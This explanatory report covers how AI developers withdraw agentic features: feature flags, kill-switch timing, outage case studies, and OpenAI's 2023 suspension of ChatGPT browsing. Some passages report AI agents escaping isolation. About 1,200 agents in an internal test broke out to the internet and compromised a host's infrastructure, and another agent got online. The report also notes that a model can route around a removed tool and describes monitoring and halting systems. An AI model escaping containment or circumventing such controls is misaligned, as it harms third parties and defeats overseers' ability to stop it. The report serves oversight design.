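# How AI developers have switched off agentic features in deployed products

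## Agentic features and what it means to switch one off

An agentic feature lets an AI model act outside the conversation, for example by browsing the web, calling another company's service, running code or operating an app. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began adding such features in March 2023. Since then, AI developers have several times withdrawn or narrowed a feature already in use, sometimes for a few months and sometimes permanently. How they did this, and how fast, matters in practice for AI safety because it bears on whether a company can take away a model's means of acting without shutting down the whole system.

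A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), its announcement of those first features, OpenAI wrote that all a language model can do out of the box is "emit text". The text may contain correct instructions for booking a restaurant table, but another program has to carry them out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law might provide for halting AI systems, draws the line between chatbots and agentic systems here. An agentic system has direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions as well as describe them.

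### One browsing request, step by step

Suppose that in mid-2023 a ChatGPT subscriber asked which film had won best picture at that year's Academy Awards. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not supply the answer from training alone. The general mechanism that fills the gap appears in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic provides for developers who build on its Claude models. With the details of OpenAI's browsing feature filled in, the request ran roughly like this:

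1. ChatGPT's software sent the model the question, along with a description of the tools available.
2. The model generated a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is one request by the model to use an outside function, and it contains the function's name and whatever details the function needs (here, the search terms).
3. The software carried out the call. It searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and fetched a page from the results, unless the site's own instructions to automated visitors ruled that out.
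4. The software added the text of the page to the conversation and ran the model again. The model could then generate a further call or a final answer.
5. The subscriber saw the answer, with the names of the websites it drew on.

Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software does the searching and fetching, and whoever controls that software can change it without changing the model. If the software stops offering the browsing tool or rejects the model's calls to it, the model can still continue the conversation, but with older information. A developer can make this change for all users at once with a feature flag, a remotely stored setting that the software reads to decide whether a feature is on.

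Switching off a tool is more complicated when it runs on someone else's machine. Anthropic runs web search and code execution for Claude on its own servers, but shell commands, file edits and desktop control run in the customer's application. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers have defined themselves. Because Anthropic still operates the model that generates these requests, it can stop new ones, but that does not by itself stop a command that has already reached the customer's computer.

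### Kinds of agentic feature

The features that developers withdrew or narrowed between 2023 and 2026 range from fetching web pages to controlling a person's phone. The 2023 version of browsing was the most limited. OpenAI restricted it to requests that retrieve a page, which ruled out submitting forms and therefore most purchases and bookings. Third-party plugins went further by connecting ChatGPT to the services of companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. The user chose which plugins to enable, and the other company's software answered ChatGPT's requests, so a decision by either OpenAI or that company could stop a plugin from working.

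Browser agents click, type and move between pages much as a person does, which makes them useful for filling in forms, ordering and booking. OpenAI built one into its web browser, Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, this "agent mode" started as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

Other agents run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, edits files and runs programs through a terminal, a text window for typing commands. In March 2026, Anthropic extended this to pointing and clicking on the screen, and let users assign tasks from their phones through a feature named Dispatch (*Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). Other assistants operate the apps on a phone in a similar way. One is Doubao, from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

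*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information. Twenty-four of them came out, or gained major agentic abilities, in 2024 and 2025. Twenty have a documented way for users to pause or stop them while they work, but four run autonomously with no documented stop option. Two of the five browser agents don't let the user intervene once a task has begun.

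Those figures describe a control that lets a user stop one task on one account. When a developer switches off a feature, every user, or a whole class of users, loses it, including people who are in the middle of a task and have no complaint. The index contains little information about this second kind of control, and a product can have either one without the other.

### Suspension, retirement and partial restriction

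Developers take features away in three ways, and news reports tend to run them together as "pulling" or "killing" a product.

- A suspension switches a feature off with the stated intention of bringing it back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list browsing as "temporarily disabled" on 3 July 2023 and as returning on 27 September.
- A retirement ends a feature for good, usually on announced dates and with a replacement. In OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company gave Atlas users about 30 days before the browser stopped working on 9 August 2026, and directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app.
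- A partial restriction removes some uses or pathways of a feature while the rest stays on. ByteDance narrowed its Doubao phone assistant in this way within a week of launch.

A planned retirement doesn't show how quickly a company could disable a product in an emergency. OpenAI gave Atlas users thirty days to export their bookmarks and move to another browser. During an attack, it might be able to disable Atlas within minutes, or it might not be able to do so cleanly at all, and the thirty-day schedule is compatible with both. The same is true of the schedule for retiring ChatGPT plugins. A notice on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, told users that from 19 March 2024 they could no longer start conversations with plugins, but could continue existing ones until 9 April.

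A suspension is better evidence about speed, provided one measures the right interval. In an emergency, the important interval is the time between learning of a problem and switching the feature off, but companies seldom publish when they learned of the problem. The 86 days between the two entries on browsing instead measure how long OpenAI took to repair and relaunch the feature. Partial restrictions show whether a developer's controls are precise enough to remove only the troublesome use, or whether the whole feature has to be switched off.

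### Why the milder step matters

Interest in these cases comes from work on how to respond when a deployed AI system turns out to be dangerous. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the measures a developer can take after release, from blocking individual users and capping the number of requests, through restricting capabilities and uses, to shutdown. It lists limits on tool use, such as stopping a model from browsing or calling other software, as a separate measure, much less drastic than withdrawing the model from the market.

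The main argument for such an intermediate measure is that shutdown harms both the developer and its customers. It breaks the applications that other businesses have built on a model, which O'Brien and colleagues say could cause serious economic harm or even deaths in some industries. It also sends customers to competitors. A company whose only option is shutdown may therefore put it off. They mention two early shutdowns that happened quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. But both were too new for anyone to depend on them, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate more once a model is built into thousands of other products.

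Later proposals keep the same gradation under other names. Perez distinguishes "soft stops", which cut back a system's permissions or its access to tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed legal architecture for AI agents, provides for narrowing an agent's scope instead of revoking it where full termination would cause significant loss. The measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) range from monitoring, targeted isolation and automatic kill switches (controls kept ready to turn something off at once) to shutting down power supplies. Because shutting down power would have catastrophic side effects, the paper reserves it for preventing something worse.

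A developer that lacks a fine enough control may have to switch off more than it was ordered to, as happened in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. A developer can therefore remove an entire model quickly under government orders, but removing one ability while keeping the rest is a different engineering problem, and this case doesn't show whether it can be done.

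The milder step, withdrawing a tool, only helps if the model acts through that tool. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about twelve hundred agents that were supposed to stay isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Perez reports that seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Disabling an official browsing feature could not have stopped them, because they had made their own route. The agents were being tested with reduced safeguards and were not a product on sale, so the incident is not an argument against tool limits in ordinary deployments. But a successful feature withdrawal shows only that the developer controls its own software, and gives much weaker assurance about a system that works around its limits. O'Brien and colleagues add that the measures on their list assume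 users reach the model through the developer's servers. Most of those measures cannot be enforced once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

This report relies heavily on past cases because there is little other evidence. Perez compared the safety frameworks of the leading developers and found that none provides for halting a model already running. He also had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually technical capacity for agentic systems, and legal or institutional authority to act for informational and economic harms. A database of harms will contain many systems that nobody stopped, so the 80 percent is a poor estimate of how often developers fail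 to act when they want to. Documented withdrawals involve developers that did want to act and had to use whatever controls they had.

### Four questions for each case

Developers withdraw features for reasons that range from content appearing where it should not have to a change in product strategy. We can still compare the cases by asking four questions about each.

A developer might switch off a feature by changing a setting on its own servers, updating an app, cancelling access to another company's service, or reaching an agreement with a phone maker. Companies rarely say which method they used, and often one has to infer it from what users saw.

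A withdrawal can be timed over three periods: from the first report of a problem to the decision, from the decision to the feature being off for everyone, and from then until the feature returns, if it does. A single figure for "response time" usually covers only one of them.

The direct test of whether the milder step was mild is what kept working afterward. When OpenAI ended Atlas, for instance, people lost the browser, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that they kept their ChatGPT conversations. The test also covers runs in progress, meaning agent tasks that had already started when the developer switched the feature off. An agent that halts after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel leaves its user worse off than if it had never started.

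O'Brien and colleagues argue that a company that pulls a product for safety reasons may lose ground to competitors that do not, and that this is a reason for industry-wide arrangements. If several developers switch off the same kind of feature in the same week, they may be acting together, by agreement or under a common instruction, or each may have decided independently. These cases look the same from outside, but only joint action is evidence that rivals can coordinate.

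## How a developer turns off a feature already in use

Developers often use feature flags to change online services without users having to install anything, and they commonly use them to withdraw features too. OpenAI has disclosed that it uses flags. In September 2025, it announced that it was buying Statsig, which sells software for feature flags and for testing product changes on groups of users. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was a Statsig customer and that the platform had played "a central role" in how it released products. The price was $1.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025). OpenAI did not list the features it controls with flags.

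### Inside a feature flag

Suppose a developer offers a browser agent and controls it with a flag. The flag's record on the developer's servers might contain four rules: off in one country where the feature is not yet legal, on for the developer's own staff, on for 25 percent of paying subscribers, and off for everyone else. The software goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits the user. A kill switch is another rule at the top of the list. When an engineer activates it, the feature turns off for every user.

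The record is data, so an engineer can edit it without building and releasing a new version of the program. Undoing a change to the program itself tends to take longer. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that on 9 July 2025 a faulty code change raised error rates in ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes, until engineers rolled the code back.

A rule can only sort users by what the developer knows about them, such as their country, subscription, employer or app version. In June 2026, Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities.

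The 25 percent rule requires the software to pick the same quarter of subscribers on every visit, so that the feature doesn't come and go. The software does this with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It joins the flag's name to the user's identifier, hashes the combination, divides the result by 10,000 and keeps the remainder. This gives each user a fixed position between 0 and 9,999, and the feature is on for positions below a threshold. At 25 percent the threshold is 2,500, so a subscriber at position 1,842 has the browser agent. She keeps it if the developer raises the threshold to 5,000 and loses it if the developer cuts the threshold to 1,000. The developer doesn't have to store a list of who has the feature. Because the hashed text includes the flag's name, users' positions change from one flag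 to the next, and the same people aren't always the first to get new features.

A developer can also withdraw a feature by lowering the threshold over several days and watching for complaints. In an emergency, the developer can set the threshold to zero immediately.

A busy service may need a flag's value thousands of times a second, too often to contact a central database each time, so each server keeps a copy in memory (a cache). The server either refreshes this copy at intervals or receives changes from the flag service over an open connection. Apps on phones and computers often fetch their flags at launch and save them on the device. For a short while after an engineer changes the rule, some servers still have the old copy. A user whose requests go to different servers may see the feature disappear, return and disappear again.

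The developer also has to decide what a server does when it cannot reach the flag service. Most systems keep using their last copy of the flag settings. A server that has just restarted has no copy, so it uses a default value in the program. If that default is "on", a restart at the wrong moment can turn a withdrawn feature back on. If it is "off", a fault in the flag service turns the feature off for everybody. Engineers call a system fail-open if it keeps running when its controls are unavailable, and fail-closed if it stops.

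### Where to make the cut

A flag has no effect until software reads it and behaves differently. A developer can put that check at several points between a user's click and the outside world, and the choice determines what keeps running when the feature is off.

The easiest method is to hide the browser agent's button in the app. The servers behind the app still accept requests for the agent, though most people will conclude that it is gone. People with an older version of the app can keep using it, as can programmers who send requests directly, and runs already in progress continue.

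A more thorough method is to remove the tool from the list that the software sends to the model. In a new conversation, the model will then normally answer without it. A run in progress is less predictable, because the text that the model works from still includes its earlier tool calls, and it may generate another in the same form. The model may also use a different tool for the same purpose. If it has lost its browser but can still run code, for example, it might download a page with a few lines of Python. This matters mainly if the developer removed the browser because of what the model did on the web, rather than to fix a bug in the tool.

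The software that executes tool calls is a better place for the check, since every call to the tool has to pass through it. A refusal there applies to old apps, direct requests and runs in progress. The conversation can continue, and the model receives an error message instead of a result. It may spend the rest of the run trying alternatives, which costs money but does no harm if the other tools are safe. However, a call that has already begun will normally finish, and a program that an earlier call started, such as a long script, keeps running until someone ends it separately.

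Many agents act through accounts that their users hold with other companies. The developer can revoke the agent's access token for one of these services without affecting its other connections. The company that issued the token can also revoke it without the developer's involvement. Some services check every token against a central record, so revocation is nearly immediate. Others accept any token with a valid signature until it expires, so revocation only prevents renewal. Expiry can also interrupt a task before it finishes. In November 2026, a user reported on OpenAI's community forum that batch jobs failed when they ran longer than the one-hour lifetime of their token.

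It is also hard to revoke attackers' tokens without cutting off legitimate users. In August 2025, Salesloft and the software company Salesforce revoked access to customers' Salesforce records for Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for company websites, after attackers had stolen tokens from it. This stopped the attackers but also cut off every business that was using the agent as intended.

Anthropic had a similar problem a year later but could limit its response to the affected accounts. In the last week of August 2026 it began forcibly signing out some Claude users, according to Zorz's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026). Malware on their computers had copied the session cookies that keep a browser signed in. Anyone who holds such a cookie can use the account without a password or a second login step. Ending the sessions made the stolen cookies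 useless. Anthropic also removed saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It warned users that signing them out "stops the stolen sessions, but it doesn't remove the malware", which could steal the next session as soon as they logged in again. The company did not disclose how many people it had signed out, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026).

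A forced sign-out cuts users off from the whole product, including ordinary chat, and they can't return unless the login service is working. During an outage on 29 September 2026, many users could not sign in, and Anthropic asked those who were still signed in not to sign out (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API*, 2026). If Anthropic had needed to end stolen sessions with a forced sign-out that afternoon, it would have locked out legitimate users until the login service recovered.

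Finally, a developer can block outgoing network traffic from the machines that run its tools. This blocks even routes that nobody planned for, including any that a model has found for itself, provided all traffic passes through the blocked point. Every other feature that shares the connection also fails. An agent behind the block can still edit files or run programs on its own machine. In research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

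Business plans commonly let an administrator turn a feature off for everyone in the organisation without waiting for the developer. Anthropic's public documentation for Claude Code describes settings that an organisation manages remotely and that the program on each employee's computer applies. Such a setting lets a cautious employer act early, but it doesn't affect anyone outside the organisation, and it relies on a check made on the employee's machine.

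### How long a cut takes

The time between the start of a problem and the end of the last harmful action has four parts:

**total delay = detection + decision + propagation + time for runs in progress to end**

Detection lasts until someone at the company learns of the problem. Decision lasts until someone with the authority orders the feature turned off. Propagation lasts until the new setting reaches every server. The last part depends on where in the software the developer put the check for that setting.

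A hypothetical agent runs on servers that refresh their flags every 60 seconds. Each run lasts 30 minutes and consists of back-to-back tool calls that take 20 seconds each. An engineer now switches the flag to "off".

If the software reads the flag only when a run starts, a server that refreshed just before the change will accept new runs for almost 60 more seconds. A run that starts at the end of that time can last 30 minutes, so actions can continue for up to 31 minutes after the change. If the software reads the flag before every tool call, actions can continue for up to 80 seconds, because a 20-second call can begin just before the server refreshes.

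| When the software reads the flag | Longest time until actions end | Calls that one run can still start |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a run | 31 minutes | 90 |
| Before every tool call | 80 seconds | 3 |

On a large service, how often the system checks whether the feature is still on makes a large difference, even for typical runs. If 200 runs start each minute, about 6,000 are in progress when the engineer turns the feature off. The average server receives the change 30 seconds late, so around 100 more runs start. About 3,100 runs are still active 15 minutes later if the system checks only at the start of each run, but none are active after 80 seconds if it checks before every call.

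Checking the flag often takes little computing time, because each check reads a copy in the server's own memory. OpenAI does something comparable for billing. According to ZenML, a company that makes tools for running AI systems, OpenAI checks rate limits and then credits for each request. The main drawback of switching a feature off this way is that some users' runs stop in the middle. A flag can allow for this by having three values: on, no new runs, and off. "No new runs" suits a planned retirement, when the developer has time to let work finish. During an attack, it would give the attacker up to half an hour to continue.

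A faster switch also helps little when the organisation is slow to act. Suppose that, in the example, a report takes two hours to reach the right team and the decision takes another 30 minutes. The whole episode then lasts 181 minutes if the system checks the switch at the start of each run, and a little over 151 if it checks before every call. Checking before every call cuts the technical delay by more than 95 percent but shortens the whole episode by only about a sixth.

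All of these figures assume that the servers can reach the flag service. If a server loses contact just before the engineer turns off the flag and keeps its last copy indefinitely, there is no limit on how long the feature can stay on. A developer can set a limit by making copies expire. With a five-minute expiry and a default of "off", the longest delay under per-call checks is five minutes and 20 seconds. But any fault in the flag service that lasts longer than five minutes will then turn the feature off for every customer.

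Software on a user's own device, including agents that control the desktop, such as Anthropic's Claude Dispatch, can lag much further behind. A laptop that is asleep or offline doesn't fetch new settings. An app that reads its flags only at launch may be running on week-old settings if its owner never closes it. If the installed version doesn't check a flag for the feature, the developer has to release an update and wait for people to install it, which some put off for months.

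In most commercial products the developer can still refuse the local program's requests to the model. The program can then finish its current command but do little else. The developer can turn off one feature this way without affecting others only if each request carries a label for the feature it belongs to. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell a desktop agent's request from an ordinary chat message in the same app and has to refuse both.

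### What OpenAI has disclosed about speed

OpenAI gives the most precise public figure for how long it takes to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room*, dated 9 November 2026 on the company's *Safety* news page, describes a central system that tracks jobs in its research infrastructure and can halt them, stopping a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 reports the same figure, also for research jobs, from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of the company's wider safety measures published nine days later.

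*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they detect a problem, the monitoring system can raise an alert or, depending on the risk, send the job's identifier to Control Room to stop the job. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The 35-second delay comes from a cache in this permission check, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

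This is the per-call design from the worked example, with the check at the model instead of the tool. Blocking new output from the model prevents all new tool calls, but it also stops the conversation. A command that the job had already issued to another machine would presumably need to be stopped separately.

The 35 seconds cover only the last two parts of the delay. For the decision, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. That limit is about fifty times as long as the 35-second halt. Detection and decision can take even longer. The September 2026 case that preceded one of OpenAI's training pauses lasted two and a half hours from start to stop, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

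The figure also doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because Control Room governs internal jobs, which OpenAI starts, owns and can stop without inconveniencing a customer. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised architecture and already have ways to take models offline and handle emergencies. A centralised system should be easier to switch off, but OpenAI didn't say how long that would take.

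For public products, the evidence is more indirect. OpenAI's status page, where the company reports faults, lists agents separately from the rest of ChatGPT. On 11 November 2026, it showed a full outage of the "Agent" component alone because users could not start new Workspace Agent runs (OpenAI, *Unable to start new Workspace Agent runs*, 2026). OpenAI's API for outside developers also has an "Agents" component, which was listed as degraded on 4 December (OpenAI, *Elevated error rates in the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI evidently measures its agents separately, and they can fail without the company reporting trouble in ordinary chat. A deliberate switch would need the same separation, but the status page does not prove that such a switch exists.

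### When the switch itself goes wrong

Companies almost never publish how a kill switch performed on an AI feature. Operators of large computing services do publish detailed reports on their outages, and several of those outages involved a kill switch. Their systems differ from a browser agent but use similar flags, caches and central controls.

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services slowed down or failed between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. Pacific time (OpenAI, 2024). The company had rolled out new telemetry software to collect measurements from its servers, which run under Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing groups of machines. The telemetry overwhelmed the Kubernetes control plane, which gives the machines instructions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. Engineers needed the control plane to remove the telemetry, so the fault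 kept them from making the repair.

According to a timeline on BestHub, a site for software engineers, they began moving traffic away from the affected groups of machines at 3:27, 11 minutes in, but the first group did not recover until 4:36. The measures planned afterwards included an emergency way into the control plane that works even under heavy load. An off switch for an agentic feature has the same weakness if the stop command has to pass through systems that the agents can overload.

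Google took 40 minutes to turn off new code in 2025, even though it had prepared a switch in advance. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on the incident. On 29 May 2025, Google added the code to Service Control, the program that authorises requests to its cloud services. The code had a "red button" to turn it off, but Google had not put it behind a feature flag, so it could not enable the code for a few internal projects first. Nothing triggered the code until 12 June, when someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

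Engineers began work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout was complete within 40. So even with a ready-made switch, it took half an hour from finding the cause to put the switch into effect everywhere. In one large region, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because all the restarting programs sent requests to the same database at once. Google posted its first public notice about an hour into the outage, which had also taken down the page for such notices. Google concluded that a flag would have exposed the error in testing, and promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

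Switching off a flag by mistake can disrupt a service. Weeks earlier, on 19 May, a configuration change accidentally turned off a flag in another Google system. According to Google Cloud (2025), this disrupted its virtual machines for eight hours and 42 minutes.

On 5 December 2025, a kill switch triggered a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Engineers were rolling out protection against a newly discovered security hole when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so they turned it off with the kill switch. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but according to Cloudflare (2025), they had never applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly. A later step then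 failed because it looked for the results that the rule would have produced.

The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and everything worked again by 09:12. The problem lasted 25 minutes and affected websites accounting for about 28 percent of the traffic Cloudflare serves.

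This fault could easily recur in an agentic product. The software around a model expects a result for every tool call. If a kill switch skips the call without supplying a result, the next step may crash and end the conversation, so disabling one tool causes an outage. A developer can check for this beforehand by testing the switch on each tool separately while runs are in progress. Success with one tool is weak evidence that the switch will work on the next, as Cloudflare's engineers discovered.

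During the outage, Cloudflare's switch reached every server within seconds, as an emergency switch should. If it had gone to one percent of servers first, the error would have hurt few people. But in a real emergency, a gradual rollout leaves the dangerous feature running on the other 99 percent. Cloudflare chose more caution. It announced that configuration changes would go through the same health checks as new software, with quick ways to undo them, and made this part of a company-wide programme published two weeks later (Cloudflare, 2025). It has since completed the work that it says would have avoided the outage.

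Google and Cloudflare also decided to make more of their systems fail-open. If a check breaks, Google wants Service Control to keep serving requests, and Cloudflare wants its network to fall back on a known good state or let traffic through. OpenAI instead built Control Room to stop model output if the control system goes down. Each choice fits its purpose, because a website's owner loses out if a crashed safety check takes the site down, whereas a research job can wait until the control system is back.

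Customers depend on a commercial agent as they do on a website, but it can also do damage, as a research model can. A developer could decide tool by tool what the agent may do when the flag service is down. The software could let the agent keep reading web pages but block payments and deletions until it can confirm that they are still allowed.

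## ChatGPT browsing, suspended in July 2023 and restored that September

OpenAI switched off web browsing in ChatGPT on 3 July 2023, 52 days after it began offering the feature to all paying subscribers. It did so because ChatGPT had been displaying the full text of articles that publishers sell by subscription, not because of an attack or dangerous behavior by the model. OpenAI switched browsing back on 86 days later.

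### From launch to suspension

Browsing began in March 2023 as a test for people on a waiting list. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company began offering it to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 12 May, as a beta they had to turn on in settings. On 24 May OpenAI integrated it more closely with Microsoft's search engine and named it Browse with Bing, and on 22 June it added browsing to the phone app. Press reports date the launch to March, May or June, depending on which stage they count.

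In late June, a Reddit user posted "It looks like you can use ChatGPT to bypass paywalls", according to MobileSyrup's *ChatGPT’s ‘Browse with Bing’ feature helped users bypass paywalls*. Jeffrey (2023) writes in *OpenAI yanks Bing integration from ChatGPT* that the example was an article from The Atlantic. Jeffrey objected to reports that users were "exploiting" the feature, since they only had to ask for the article's text.

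Jeffrey did not know whether the fault affected other sites, but it affected at least one other, Fortune's. AI Breakfast's *How to Use ChatGPT to Navigate Around Paywalls*, a newsletter of Monday 26 June, compared ChatGPT's output with a Fortune article that its writers had paid to read, and found an exact copy. This is the earliest report with a firm date. The newsletter called the flaw a recent discovery, so the Reddit post may be a few days older.

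A Twitter user also raised the problem with Microsoft's head of Bing. He replied that Bing Chat, Microsoft's own chatbot, had a mechanism to keep paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had marked the page as paywalled. He said he would tell OpenAI to "double-check this". Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (2023), published on 5 July, places the exchange "a week or so" earlier, so around 28 June.

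OpenAI disabled browsing the following Monday. On its help page, quoted in *OpenAI Disables ChatGPT Bing Web Browser Plugin* (Nicastro, 2023), OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might "inadvertently" comply when a user asked for the full text of a page. OpenAI said it had acted "out of an abundance of caution" and would bring the beta back as quickly as possible. It also announced the decision on Twitter. Nicastro dates the posts to 3 July, while *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw* (Mogg, 2023) dates them to 4 July, probably because of time zones.

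### What the cut removed

OpenAI did not say how it switched browsing off. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why did my 'Web browsing' option disappear?*, one subscriber reported that the option was there until they refreshed the page, and that the same had happened to friends. Another found that the browsing switch had also gone from the settings menu. Nicastro reports that a pop-up on the home screen announced the suspension.

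These accounts are consistent with a feature flag that ChatGPT's website reads when the page loads. They show that the option disappeared without website users having to install anything, but not whether OpenAI had only hidden it or had also blocked browsing requests. A subscriber who left an old page open might have been able to keep browsing for a while. None of the accounts describes what happened to searches already under way, or covers the phone app, which had offered browsing for only 11 days.

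When OpenAI introduced browsing, it wrote that the feature ran in a service isolated from the rest of its infrastructure, so it should have been able to shut down that service easily without disrupting ordinary chat. Whether or not it did, the suspension was narrow. GPT-4, the model that subscribers used for browsing, remained available. On 6 July, three days after the suspension, OpenAI began giving all Plus subscribers another tool, code interpreter, through the same settings panel.

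Code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the model writes, could not replace the browser because OpenAI had blocked internet access from the machine that ran the code.

OpenAI left ChatGPT one route to the web, through third-party plugins that could read web pages. DataDome's *How ChatGPT Plugins Work & What They Mean for Your Business* (2023) tested two of these plugins in June. DataDome sells software that detects automated visitors, so it has an interest in finding visitors that are hard to detect, but its method was simple. It asked ChatGPT to read a post on DataDome's own blog and examined the incoming request.

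The WebPilot plugin's request came from an automated copy of Google's Chrome browser and did not identify itself as ChatGPT. Link Reader's request did identify itself as ChatGPT, but it came from an Amazon server outside the range of addresses that OpenAI had published. In both cases the plugin's maker, not OpenAI, apparently fetched the page, so switching off OpenAI's own browser would not have affected either plugin.

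Subscribers soon turned to these substitutes. In *Why did my 'Web browsing' option disappear?*, people recommended WebPilot and VoxScript, and the maker of a third plugin, Web Requests, promoted it. Link Reader disappeared from the plugin store in August, but several other plugins could still read the web, according to Search Engine Journal's *Link Reader Disappears From ChatGPT Plugin Store* (2023). The article suggests OpenAI may have removed Link Reader to protect publishers. Nobody confirmed this, and the plugin's maker could also have withdrawn it. On 7 September, BGR's *How to connect ChatGPT to the internet* (2023) was still advising readers on alternatives.

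The suspension removed OpenAI's browser from ChatGPT, but subscribers who installed a plugin such as WebPilot could still have ChatGPT read web pages. This was an odd result for publishers, because a site could recognise OpenAI's browser by name and block it, while WebPilot looked much like an ordinary visitor. DataDome tested WebPilot only on a free blog post, so whether it could also get past paywalls is unknown.

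### Seven days to act and 86 to return

The dated events give four intervals.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing opens to all Plus subscribers, 12 May | First dated public report, 26 June | 45 |
| First dated public report, 26 June | OpenAI disables browsing, 3 July | 7 |
| OpenAI disables browsing, 3 July | Browsing returns, 27 September | 86 |
| Browsing returns, 27 September | OpenAI ends the beta, 17 October | 20 |

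OpenAI took at least seven days after the first public report to switch off browsing. In the delay formula, those days include any remaining detection time, all of the decision time (unless OpenAI had found the fault before the public did) and at least the start of propagation. The time spent on each stage cannot be determined because OpenAI never published when it learned of the problem or who decided what to do.

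The seven-day gap could reflect a slow or a fast response, depending on when OpenAI's staff learned of the problem. If they saw the Reddit post when it appeared, they took a week or more to decide and carry out the decision. If they first heard from Microsoft around 28 June, they took about five days. They may also have found out on the morning of 3 July and acted within hours.

The delay was longer if counted from when the fault began, but OpenAI hasn't said when that was. ChatGPT may have been able to copy paywalled articles from the first day of the beta, in which case the fault lasted 52 days and went undetected for most of that time. Alternatively, the fault may have appeared only with the changes of 24 May.

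It is also unclear how quickly the suspension took effect everywhere and what happened to requests already in progress, but these questions matter less here because browsing requests were short and could only retrieve pages. A request completed after the suspension might have copied another article, whereas a late request from an agent with access to a bank account could have moved money.

OpenAI had promised a quick repair, but browsing was off for considerably longer than it had been available to all subscribers. The company didn't explain the delay. It could have restored browsing sooner with a narrower restriction, such as refusing requests for the full text of an article. Microsoft's paywall mechanism was roughly this kind of control. Either OpenAI couldn't build a restriction it trusted or it saw no need to hurry.

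### The terms of the return

OpenAI restored browsing on 27 September for Plus subscribers and for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose—again* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that OpenAI announced this on social media without a blog post. Answers would include direct links to their sources. *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*, by Schwartz, quotes two changes that OpenAI listed for website owners. ChatGPT would now follow robots.txt and identify itself to the sites it visited.

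Robots.txt is a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. It can include separate rules for each visitor, identified by name. To keep out ChatGPT's browser, an owner could add an entry for "ChatGPT-User", the name the browser gives when it requests a page. The file cannot block anything, so it works only if the visitor's software checks and obeys it.

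The change meant ChatGPT could no longer read current New York Times stories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the Internet again*. The same was true of any site that blocked it, including pages without a paywall.

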